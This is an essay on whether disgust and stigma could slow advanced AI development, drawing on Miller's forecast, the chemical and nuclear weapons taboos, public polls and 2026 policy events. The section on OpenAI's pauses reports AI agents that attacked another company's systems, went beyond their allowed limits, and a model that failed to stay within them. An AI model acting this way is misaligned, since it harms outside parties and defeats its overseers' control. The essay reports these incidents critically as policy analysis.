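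Disgust at germline editing may also extend to the people who were edited. Adams lists social reactions against gene-modified people among the risks of editing. Lulu and Nana had no say in what He Jiankui did, but a public that learned to find edited babies repellent might treat them as contaminated.

The Forum commenter who hoped for a taboo on AGI already thought it dangerous and wanted to use disgust as a tool. They said openly what they hoped it would achieve, so they were not deceiving anyone. But the phrase "digital alien species" encourages people to be repelled by how foreign an AI system is. A harmless system could be just as foreign as a dangerous one, so this kind of disgust would not help people decide which systems to refuse. Disgust at developers who knowingly risk other people's lives would be closer to the commenter's objection. Stigma can still do harm, though, even when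 it is directed at the right people.

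## Whether AI development could be stigmatised in the same way

The commenter who hoped for a taboo on AGI did not explain how one might form. Geoffrey Miller had tried to explain this a few months earlier, in an essay that came up in the same exchange. He wrote it for a contest that asked how likely AGI was by 2043. He thought most forecasters concentrated on the technical problems and assumed that the field would keep attracting researchers and money. Miller argued that an outraged public could cut off both.

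The essay is a forecast, and Miller says in it that he takes no position on whether a backlash would be good. But in the comments, he hoped for enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades, though not so much that anyone attacked researchers.

### Miller's forecast

Miller thinks people are ready to turn against AI because they grew up with stories like *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. In his view, a backlash would need only some events that connected those stories with real products, and he expects these events to involve unemployment, sex and violence in particular.

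Miller expected a backlash within about 5 to 20 years as lawyers, accountants and programmers lost their jobs to AI. They would be educated and politically active, and would have plenty of time to organise. He also expected outrage at sexual uses, such as chatbots that imitate a customer's neighbours or former partners, and robots built to look like children. The public might come to see AI researchers as people who breed and sell digital slaves. He imagined violent uses too, such as criminals hacking self-driving cars to cause pile-ups, or sending facial-recognition drones to assassinate politicians.

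Of these, only the sexual uses would clearly provoke the disgust at bodily violations that Russell and Giner-Sorolla describe. Losing a job or a relative would be more likely to make people angry. This matters because Miller relies on contagion, which is associated more with disgust than with anger. However, the armband experiment suggests that concern for reputation could spread stigma by itself.

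Miller thinks stigma could slow AI at four points. He describes how it could spread through a company. If the public came to hate a small AI laboratory owned by a large corporation, investors would not want the corporation's shares. The price would fall, and other shareholders would sell before it fell further. The corporation would then have to close or sell the laboratory.

Miller expects that stigma would drive most researchers out of AI. Their friends, partners and parents would be ashamed of them, and they are used to being admired. They could also easily move to computer games or cybersecurity. He contrasts them with scientists who study race or sex differences, who have learned to live with hostility.

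Many investors already avoid tobacco, gambling and weapons. Miller thinks rich families, who invest for their grandchildren, would be especially reluctant to fund something that might kill those grandchildren.

Suppliers such as chip makers, cloud companies, banks, lawyers and even caterers might refuse to work with AI companies for fear of being shunned themselves. The Broad Institute's licence terms are already a small obstacle of this kind to germline editing.

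Miller expects laws to follow stigma. He thinks the United States and China could never agree to restrict AGI unless people in both countries already thought AGI was evil. If they did, citizens would report offenders, and prosecutors could use existing laws against reckless endangerment. The Chinese court that convicted He Jiankui also had to rely on an existing law.

### A backlash could miss, or come too late

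One reader of the essay agreed that a backlash was likely but doubted it would help. Most of Miller's triggers involve misuse of narrow AI, which does one kind of task, but the reader thought most of the danger came from more general systems. A parliament that responded to a scandal about sexual chatbots would probably ban sexual chatbots, and a company could obey that law and still train a system capable of mass harm.

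Miller could reply that a stigma need not fit the danger exactly. Parents who were ashamed of a daughter for working at any AI company would be ashamed whatever her job there was. But a stigma that broad would also fall on people who use AI to discover new drugs and people who try to make AI safe. It would also be hard to maintain among people who find AI useful.

Another reader worried about timing. Workers can resist a technology while employers still need them, because they can strike and governments depend on the taxes they pay. By the time most people realise that AGI will replace them, it may be about to do so, and they will have little left to bargain with. A backlash caused by unemployment is therefore particularly likely to come too late. Sexual scandals could happen earlier, but they are more likely to lead to laws that miss the main danger.

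A third reader thought the stigma would be too weak. Many people disapprove of pornography, yet it is a huge industry that has no trouble hiring programmers. This reader thought only a stigma as strong as the one on incest or child abuse would stop AI. Miller answered that a few people can make a pornographic film with cheap equipment, whereas an AI company needs a great deal of money, skilled staff and computing power, so there are more points at which stigma could obstruct it. His answer is persuasive about the largest AI systems, but less so about smaller ones, or about a large one after somebody has put a copy online.

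Stigma may also change who does the work. If researchers who care about other people's opinions leave, those who remain will be the ones who care least, and they may also be less cautious. Miller's own example of scientists who have grown used to hostility suggests that such people exist. A field with fewer people and less money would probably still move more slowly, even if those people were more reckless.

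### Whether disgust makes a society fall behind

The sceptic on the Forum objected more generally that AI is too profitable for disgust to last. A society that felt less disgust at AI would get richer and spend its profits on more hardware and research, so it would own a growing share of the world's wealth. Other societies would have to give up some of their disgust to keep up, and the sceptic expected this competition to eventually leave none. The sceptic compared these other societies to Sears, an American retailer that failed to modernise its deliveries until it cost more to run than its customers would pay.

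To show how profitable AI is, the sceptic used a revenue figure for OpenAI that was much too high for 2023. The sceptic said that the company had spent $68 million training a model that brought in about $1 billion a month, and assumed that a tenth of this was profit after computing costs. That would be $1.2 billion a year, or about 18 times the training cost. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) gives the company's annualised revenue for 2023 as $2 billion. At the same margin, the profit would have been $200 million, or about 3 times the training cost.

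The smaller figure still supports the claim that the model paid for itself within a year, but it excludes research and staff costs. A company also has to pay for failed experiments and the next model, so it can lose money overall even when each successful model is profitable. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, so the sceptic's figure was premature but not absurd.

Small differences in growth can eventually have the effect the sceptic describes. Suppose two countries start equally rich. One embraces AI and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other rejects it and grows by 2 per cent. After 20 years the first country will be about 4.5 times as rich as the second. These rates are invented, but 10 per cent is at the low end of the 10 to 100 per cent annual returns that the sceptic thought AI could produce.

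However, countries have turned down valuable technologies before without later giving in. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from a research group that studies how societies respond to powerful technologies, describes three cases:

- Italy voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and still had a ban in 2023, although France next door had built many reactors. Such restrictions can cost a country tens of billions of dollars a year.
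- Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the experiments needed to find out.
- Companies could have tested covid vaccines sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers, and might have saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

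These cases suggest that people sometimes refuse technologies with large, near-term rewards, contrary to the sceptic's claim. They do not show that disgust was responsible, since fear of accidents and rules of medical ethics seem to explain most of the resistance. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case, though the group has not investigated it.

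It is also unclear who would have collected the rewards. If one country cooled the planet, every country would benefit. A vaccine maker that finished two months earlier would have saved lives without necessarily selling more vaccine. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt that the cases show people resisting a strong temptation. AI companies expect to keep much of the value they create, so they have more to lose by holding back. A country without nuclear reactors can buy electricity from its neighbours, but one without advanced AI might fear that its neighbours would use theirs against it.

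### A condition for restraint

The disagreement between Miller and the sceptic is mostly about the size of four quantities. Let *S* be what stigma would cost an actor, such as a company or a government, if it went ahead. Let *H* be the harm it expects to suffer from its own system, *G* what it would gain, and *L* what it would lose by falling behind. If the actor cares only about these, it will refrain when

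*S* + *H* > *G* + *L*

Miller expects *S* to become very large. The sceptic thinks *G* and *L* are already larger and will keep growing. For germline editing, *G* is small and *L* is close to zero, because a country loses almost nothing by waiting while its neighbour edits a few embryos. Even a mild stigma could therefore be enough to restrain germline editing.

For AI, *L* depends on what rivals do. Suppose two countries, A and B, could each build a dangerous system. In this invented example, building one brings a gain of 4 and an expected harm of 2, while a country that refrains when its rival builds loses 5. The loss from stigma would be 6 for A's government and 3 for B's.

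If each country expects the other to refrain, *L* is zero and the right-hand side of the condition is 4. The left-hand side is 8 for A and 5 for B, so both refrain. If each expects the other to build, the right-hand side is 9, which is more than 8 or 5, so both build. Restraint therefore lasts only while they trust each other. The table shows what happens when public feeling changes, with the starting case in the top row.

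| Change in stigma | *S* + *H* in A | *S* + *H* in B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | Both refrain if each trusts the other |
| Falls by 2 in B | 8 | 3 | Both build |
| Falls by 2 in B, rises by 2 in A | 10 | 3 | Only B builds |

In the middle row, B builds regardless of what A does, because 3 is less than 4. A would then lose by falling behind, so it builds too, even though its people are as disgusted as before. In the bottom row, A's people are disgusted enough to hold out, but the dangerous system exists anyway. Whether anyone builds it depends on the least reluctant country able to do so, so campaigners in A cannot prevent it by persuading only their own public.

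Having more possible builders makes this worse. If each has a 95 per cent chance of refraining and they decide independently, the chance that all refrain is 90 per cent with 2 builders, 60 per cent with 10, and 8 per cent with 50. A taboo shared by all of them would improve these odds, because their decisions would no longer be independent.

A country with no disgust at AI is not a problem if it cannot build a dangerous system, so Miller's point about suppliers may matter more than his point about laws. If such a country needs chips that only companies in another country can make, disgust in that other country can stop it too. The sceptic thought that an agreement among some countries would merely free TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures advanced chips, to make them for everyone else. That would happen if TSMC stayed outside the agreement. But if its owners, its staff or the Taiwanese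 government shared the disgust, the countries outside the agreement would have to build their own factories, which would at least take time.

The condition also implies that a government would refrain without stigma if it were sure its own system would destroy it, since *H* alone would be enough. Stigma matters more when the builders doubt the danger or expect it to fall on other people. If B's system might kill everyone, A's refraining removes only the additional risk from A's own system, so *H* is smaller than the danger to the world would suggest.

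### The taboo on chemical weapons

Armies want weapons that work, so a taboo on an effective weapon is a better precedent for AI than a ban on a medical procedure that few people need. One example is chemical weapons, though their history is less simple than Miller suggests in saying that they were fairly easy to ban after the horrors of the First World War.

Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, point out that a conference at The Hague banned asphyxiating shells in 1899, before any existed. The delegates agreed largely because they did not think the ban would matter. Germany still used chlorine gas in the First World War, but diplomats who wanted new bans in the 1920s could say that they were only repeating an old rule. The resulting Geneva Protocol of 1925 became the basis of the modern taboo. The parliaments that banned germline editing before CRISPR were also banning something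 that nobody could yet do.

In the 1920s, the chemical industry and the military departments responsible for gas exaggerated its dangers, especially in Britain and the United States, because they wanted tariffs and larger budgets. They unintentionally helped create the public fear that led to the new bans. Companies that advertise how dangerous their AI might become could be taking the same risk.

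The taboo on gas seems to have restrained powerful governments when they had something to gain by breaking it. Armies' later restraint is usually explained by fear that the other side would retaliate with gas. But Price and Tannenwald note that the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels during the Second World War, when it would have been very effective and Japan posed no threat of retaliating in kind. They also argue that many armies were unprepared to use gas partly because of earlier legal and moral opposition.

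The taboo on chemical weapons protected some people better than others. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and argued that Ethiopians did not deserve to be treated as a civilised nation. Iraq used gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s but did not admit it until the last year of the fighting. A taboo on reckless AI could have a similar gap if people condemned recklessness at home but excused it in a weapon meant for an enemy.

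Secrecy and denial can help a taboo survive being broken. Price (2013) argues that the chemical attack in Syria that year strengthened the taboo on chemical weapons, because both sides denied responsibility and so accepted that no legitimate government would do such a thing. In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, he attributes the taboo's strength more to history than to law. People never got used to pictures of civilians choking on gas the way they did to pictures of bombed cities. A taboo on AI would be harder to establish, since many people already use AI every day and no longer find it strange.

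### The taboo on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons were not always taboo. In 1956 the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Arthur Radford, predicted that the world would come to accept their use. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, explains why he was wrong. A worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons all worked to make their use unthinkable, while the US government resisted because it wanted to remain free to use them. The Soviet Union helped out of self-interest, because the West relied more on nuclear weapons than it did. American approval of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell from 86 per cent in 1945 to just over 50 per cent in 1994.

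This is encouraging for Miller, because campaigners stigmatised a technology that the world's most powerful government wanted to keep respectable. It also answers part of the sceptic's argument, because the United States did not drop a bomb in Korea or during the crises over Berlin, even though it had almost no reason to fear nuclear retaliation in the early years. Price and Tannenwald attribute this restraint partly to morality, but also to luck, a shortage of bombs, and doubts about their effectiveness.

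The nuclear taboo is against using nuclear weapons first. Tannenwald says that it does not entirely forbid governments to acquire them or prepare to use them. In her book *The Nuclear Taboo*, she notes that arsenals became larger and deadlier during most of the Cold War. The taboo on chemical weapons was similarly limited for a long time. Some delegates accepted the bans of the 1920s precisely because they could go on preparing for gas warfare, and a treaty against making and keeping such weapons did not follow until 1993.

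A taboo on using AI, with no taboo on developing it, might not be enough. An AI system that can act by itself could do serious harm while its developers are still training or testing it, whereas a nuclear warhead does nothing until somebody launches it. In one respect, though, a taboo on use might work better for AI than for nuclear weapons. Governments get some benefit from a nuclear weapon they never use, because it deters their enemies, but a company earns little from an AI system that nobody is willing to use. If customers stayed away, investors would have less reason to pay for the next system, although governments that wanted AI for their armies would still pay.

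Governments have sometimes stopped developing technologies as well. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas, reports that states began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. He thinks people underestimate how common this is because they remember the weapons governments built better than the ones they cancelled. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

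Some governments held back because they thought a project would fail or cost too much, and some because of internal quarrels. Moral concern or public pressure seemed to matter in only a few cases. Maas also identifies features that made it easier for one country or company to stop on its own, such as a long and uncertain path with no profitable product along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He finds these weaker or missing in AI. A government could cancel a nuclear-powered aircraft before anyone used it, but AI companies sell useful products at each stage of development.

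Tannenwald also thinks the nuclear taboo is more fragile than the taboo on incest, which survives even though people often break it. A single nuclear attack might make others acceptable unless governments responded very firmly. A taboo on reckless AI development could be at least as fragile if the first developer to break it became rich.

### Germline editing and AI compared

The comparison with weapons shows that stigma can restrain powerful actors from at least some acts. It may also have restrained people who wanted to edit embryos. Whether it could restrain AI developers in the same way depends on how similar AI is to embryo editing.

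| Feature | Heritable editing | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundary | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | None that everyone accepts |
| Visible victim | A particular child | Often many people slightly harmed, or a disaster that has not happened |
| Number of actors | Hundreds or thousands of scientists with the skill | A few companies at the frontier, but many more once others can copy a system |
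| Existing users | Almost none | A very large number of people and businesses |
| Ease of detection | Easy to hide at first, but the child's DNA keeps the evidence | Large data centres are easy to find, but what they are doing is not |

The most important difference may be that germline editing has a clearer boundary than AI development. A doctor who places an edited embryo in a uterus knows that she has crossed a line, and so does everyone who hears about it. AI developers improve their systems in many steps, and no single step is obviously the one that makes a system dangerous. One proposal is to draw the line at a fixed amount of training computation. Officials could check this more easily than whether a system was dangerous, but few people would be disgusted by a developer exceeding the limit. The limit could also become outdated as developers learned to do more with less computation.

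People find it easier to care about a child like Lulu or Nana than about a probability of harm. Some victims of AI are just as easy to picture, such as a teenager whose classmates make fake pornographic images of her. Her case could well provoke disgust, but at the images and the classmates who made them rather than at AI development. If a reckless developer caused a disaster that killed most people, any taboo that followed would come too late to save the victims.

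Frontier AI would be easier to stigmatise than embryo editing in one respect, because far fewer organisations can afford to build the largest AI systems than there are scientists able to edit an embryo. Campaigners would therefore know whose staff, investors and suppliers to approach. But these organisations also compete more directly than fertility scientists do, so each would lose more by stopping alone.

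AI is harder to stigmatise than germline editing because many people already use it. Unlike the bans on germline editing, a ban on AI would take away a tool people rely on at work, and many would have to condemn something they had done themselves. People sometimes turn against familiar products, as many have against cigarettes, but it usually takes a long time. A narrower taboo on reckless development would not require anyone to give up existing products, though users might still resent missing out on better ones later.

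Detection is difficult for both technologies. He Jiankui kept his experiment secret until the twins had been born. A large data centre uses too much electricity to hide, but AI Impacts points out that an inspector might struggle to tell whether it was being used to train a new AI system or update a search engine. In the two-country example, if A wrongly suspects B of building in secret, A has a reason to start, and B then has a reason to follow.

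A single violation could also do more harm with AI than with germline editing. When He Jiankui broke the prohibition, he endangered a few children. AI Impacts notes that one powerful AI system might be enough to endanger the whole world, so a taboo that worked as well as the restrictions on nuclear power would still be inadequate. A taboo on the most dangerous kind of AI might have to succeed every time, whereas germline editing can remain rare even if the taboo against it occasionally fails.

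AI Impacts thinks the world would be much safer if people thought building AI in defiance of regulations was as villainous as building an unauthorised nuclear reactor. This would be a taboo on breaking the rules rather than on AI, so people could support it and still use chatbots. It would also have a clear boundary, but only once governments had agreed on rules and could tell who was breaking them.

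## How people, firms and governments have reacted to AI so far

The public would have to condemn the act of building AI before it would treat a reckless developer like someone who builds an unauthorised nuclear reactor. Most research on moral opposition to AI instead concerns particular uses of it.

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues studied several uses of AI. They first looked for moral language in American news headlines, and found about as much in headlines about AI as in those about vaccines or genetically modified food. They analysed 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024, and the sharpest rise in moral language came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to a summary of the research quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026).

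The team then asked representative samples of Americans about uses such as AI art, romantic companions and legal tools. Between 6 and 44 per cent opposed each use outright. Most of these opponents said that no benefit would change their minds, that a little was as wrong as a lot, and that the use would be wrong anywhere. Scott and colleagues used very similar statements about modified food, so these answers may have the same weakness.

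However, the team tested behaviour by inviting participants back 75 or 573 days later to do a task in which using AI would have helped them. People whose earlier moral opposition was one standard deviation higher used AI 42 per cent less. People who had merely misread a survey question would be unlikely to act on their answer more than a year later, but people who doubt that AI works well would also use it less.

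A single underlying attitude explained people's answers about all the uses better than separate worries about each use did. This would help a stigma spread from AI art to AI in general, as Miller expects. But the team measured moral conviction, not disgust, and the uses did not include training a more powerful system.

Other researchers found that much of the opposition depends on how well AI works. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about a sample of 940 occupations. Participants first considered AI as it was, then AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations they supported automating rose from 30 to 58 per cent. Another 12 per cent stayed off-limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. *Are some applications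 of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports repugnance scores, on a seven-point scale, of 5.91 for replacing clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers and 2.17 for file clerks. "Repugnant" here means inherently wrong whatever the benefits, so a person could give a high score without feeling revulsion.

Disgust may not be needed to predict which uses of AI people will accept. In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026), 589 Americans each judged 12 uses from a list of 100. They ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated how acceptable it was. Together, the five qualities predicted 91.4 per cent of the variation in average acceptability between uses. However, averages are much easier to predict than one person's opinion, and some people may have ticked "unnatural" because they felt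 disgusted. People with more experience of AI were also more accepting of it.

In May 2026, Chan and Kurtis registered an experiment that would avoid some of the problems with the food surveys (*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They planned to offer about 1,500 Americans steadily better AI weapons or AI judges, with improvements rising from 1 to 100 per cent, and to identify the people who refused every offer. Participants would also decide how much money went to a group that campaigns against such systems, and changing the amount would come at some cost to themselves.

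### Sexual uses, companions and art

Miller predicted that sexual uses of AI would cause outrage, and people do report disgust at them. In a study described in *Researchers find reverse sexual double standard in sextech use* (Dolan, 2025), 371 adults rated how disgusting it was to use various sexual technologies. Erotic chatbots disgusted people more than sex toys did, and sex robots disgusted them most. But the average ratings were all around or below the midpoint of the scale, and the researchers did not ask whether the disgust was moral or physical. People also judged men more harshly than women for using the same device, which suggests they were reacting to the user at least as much as to the technology.

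Sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people, have an obvious victim. In a survey of 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States, 18 per cent said they had deliberately viewed such images, and 3.2 per cent had made, shared or threatened to share them. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that women were much more likely than men to feel disgust at the creator, meaning the person who made the image rather than the company that trained the model. This disgust is not universal. *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes*, from the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, reports that about a quarter of 1,700 people in England and Wales agreed or felt neutral when asked whether it was acceptable to make, view, share or sell sexual deepfakes without consent.

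Artists' hostility to AI has been intense but not always lasting. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed Chinese painters who were curious about AI in 2021 and firmly against it by 2022, when one complained that AI pictures were all "shallow, soulless". By 2024 some had chosen to experiment with it, while others had reluctantly given in to pressure from clients, peers and competitors. The sceptic on the Forum predicted the same process for whole societies.

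Anger and anxiety seem more typical than disgust as reactions to AI in general. In an interview with Education Week (2026) about a survey of Americans aged 14 to 29, a researcher said these were now the group's most common feelings about AI. Anger fits the complaint that companies are taking people's jobs or risking their lives. It could motivate campaigns and laws, though without the sense of contamination that comes with disgust.

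Few of these studies measure attitudes toward building an advanced system. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer, with a question about whether governments should ban AI that has experiences of its own. On a scale where zero is neutral, the public averaged −0.13, slightly against a ban. AI researchers, the people a taboo would most need to restrain, were more opposed, averaging −0.91.

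### Polls on slowing or banning advanced AI

Polls are a better guide to what Americans think of frontier development, though pollsters rarely ask about feelings. Several polls concern superintelligence, or AI smarter than humans. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported an early one in 2023. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults. The two most recent polls appear in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

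| Date | Reported by | View | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Vox | Regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 64% |
| September 2026 | Common Dreams | Congress should pause advanced AI until a regulator sets rules, and ban superintelligence | 68% |
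| October 2026 | Los Angeles Times | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

The survey questions differ too much to show a trend, but a majority already wanted to prevent superintelligence in 2023, before the incidents of 2026. Like the early bans on germline editing, this opposition came before much evidence of harm, which is the first sign of disgust. However, people had also heard many predictions of harm by then.

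The 2025 figure combines two different views. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while 34 per cent would allow it once it was shown to be safe and controllable. The first group may include both people who would refuse even a safe system and people who think no such system could be safe.

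Support also depends on what people think they would give up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. People could hold these views and still want a ban on superintelligence if they see it as separate from the AI used to compete with China, but a government might struggle to separate the two.

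People also use AI despite disapproving of it. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In an October poll, 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A third saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction. Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* reports that 51 per cent of young Americans used generative AI at least weekly, the same as a year earlier, although more of them were angry about AI.

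People who disapprove of AI can sensibly keep using a chatbot and vote for a pause without being hypocrites, because giving it up would lose them a useful tool and do almost nothing to slow development. But companies earn money from reluctant users too. Disapproval has also fallen before. The share of Americans who said AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, before rising to 39 per cent in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

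### Researchers, investors and suppliers

Miller expected stigma to obstruct AI by driving away researchers, investors and suppliers, and by leading to new laws. Researchers have protested the most. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. That September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of "gambling with our lives". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed with him that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

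Their reasons differed from the embarrassment in front of friends and family that Miller predicted. Coxon said that his industry was dangerous and that "neither company is acting responsibly". This moral condemnation is aimed at recklessness rather than at AI itself, so it is probably the closest thing yet to the taboo that the Forum commenter wanted. But the companies show little sign of being short of staff. Evan Hubinger still leads some of Anthropic's safety research, although he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10 per cent.

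Investors have shown even less reluctance. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (Reuters, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation well above the $852 billion of that March. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. Some investors may privately avoid AI on moral grounds, but others have invested more than enough to make up for their absence.

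Miller's chain of refusals by suppliers has not appeared either. No large chip maker or cloud company seems to have turned AI developers away because it disapproved of them. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, which makes a programming tool, but this was because SpaceX, the owner of a rival AI developer, had bought Cursor.

The public may have more influence over land for data centres. About two-thirds of Americans oppose new ones, and even more oppose one in their own community. A town that refuses planning permission can delay a developer, much as a supplier could. But residents may be objecting to the noise or electricity demand rather than to AI, and the developer can look for another town.

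### What governments have done

The best-known call for a ban was a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025. It asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included five Nobel laureates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the Duchess of Sussex. In John Evans's terms, the statement's two conditions are speed bumps rather than a barrier, because developers could in principle meet both. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in a press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the institute's own poll, in which 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development and the other 95 per cent included people who had no view.

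A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would go further. It would halt advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban programs that surpass human thinking and resist being shut down. The bill would be closer to a barrier, but Congress had not passed it by early October.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, so the accord in effect relies on stigma to punish a company that breaks it. But Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", so he is unlikely to lead the condemnation.

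A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold further talks on advanced AI. The agreement shows that rivals can begin to cooperate because both want to avoid accidents. It does not test Miller's prediction that the two countries would restrict AGI only once people in both thought it evil, because neither government has agreed to restrict anything.

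Some laws restrict repellent uses of AI but leave powerful systems alone, as one of Miller's readers feared. The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same law bans AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. In July, China introduced rules for AI services that imitate human companions. New York, however, has a law on frontier models that takes effect in January 2027.

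### Why OpenAI paused

AI companies paused or shelved work several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped most work that involved letting its most capable models use tools. It then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

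The stated reasons were incidents and test results. OpenAI's August pauses followed an attack by its own AI agents on another company's systems. News agencies disagree about which incident prompted the September pause, but both accounts involve agents going where they were not supposed to. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its limits. OpenAI was not treating the training as taboo, since it had already restarted the large run it delayed in August and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

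In the condition for restraint, this looks like a rise in *H*, the harm a company expects from its own system, and not in *S*, the cost of stigma. The two are hard to separate, because a company whose agents attack other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations as well as contempt. OpenAI was also trying to raise money, and investors might prefer a company that looks careful. Public anger may have made the pauses longer or more public. But a company with no fear of stigma would still have had good reason to stop when it could not control its agents.

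The pauses also suggest that rivals do not always exploit each other's restraint. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. Each of these delays lasted only weeks or months, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would give up a profitable system for good.

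### The harm stigma could do

Ordinary users of AI already face stigma. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) interviewed young adults who had relationships with AI companions, and some said they felt ashamed. One man said he had to lie to his artist friends about using AI. Making him ashamed does nothing to stop a company from training a dangerous model, even if many people would probably prefer that he talked to a human partner.

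Stigma can also make people work less well. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. When an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its advice less often and made more mistakes. De Mello and colleagues found that attitudes to different uses of AI mostly go together, which would make it harder for a campaign to stigmatize reckless developers without also embarrassing people who use AI to sort images.

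Companies may become secretive if they expect contempt, just as users may if they expect mockery. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their systems' misconduct in 2026, and outsiders learned a lot from them. If the public punishes companies that disclose incidents more than those that hide them, companies will disclose fewer incidents. Campaigners can answer that secrecy should be stigmatised too, and that laws could require companies to report incidents. Employees who are ashamed of a cover-up may also expose it.

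The most cautious staff may leave first. Turner, for example, says his job at DeepMind was to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. But he can now criticise the industry freely, and staff who stay may have less influence than they hope. Whether the departures do more good than harm depends partly on who replaces the staff who leave, which outsiders can't easily see.

Attitudes to AI could also become a sign of party loyalty. About three-quarters of Democrats told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. If condemning AI came to mean supporting the Democrats, a taboo would lose much of its force whenever Republicans governed. Social Europe warns the European left against a similar culture war. So far the division is limited. Seventy-two per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans supported the Sanders and Casar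 proposal, and most supporters of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control.

Moral conviction can also make compromise harder. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) argues in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* that people who refuse to have anything to do with AI have less say in how others regulate it. Defenders of refusal can point out that AI companies have money and lobbyists that most of their critics lack. For people with so little influence, refusing to take part may be the only protest that anyone notices. Campaigners also often need supporters who will not settle for the first concession.

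The worst possibility is violence. Miller hoped for a stigma too weak to make anyone attack researchers, but nobody can control exactly how strongly the public feels. A campaign that stirred up both anger and disgust could be dangerous even if its leaders condemned violence. Its defenders might say that the greater danger is the belief that AI companies are about to kill everyone, which some of the companies' own researchers have publicly expressed. People who believe this may be more likely to turn violent if they have no lawful way to act on it, such as signing a petition, picketing an office or voting for a pause.
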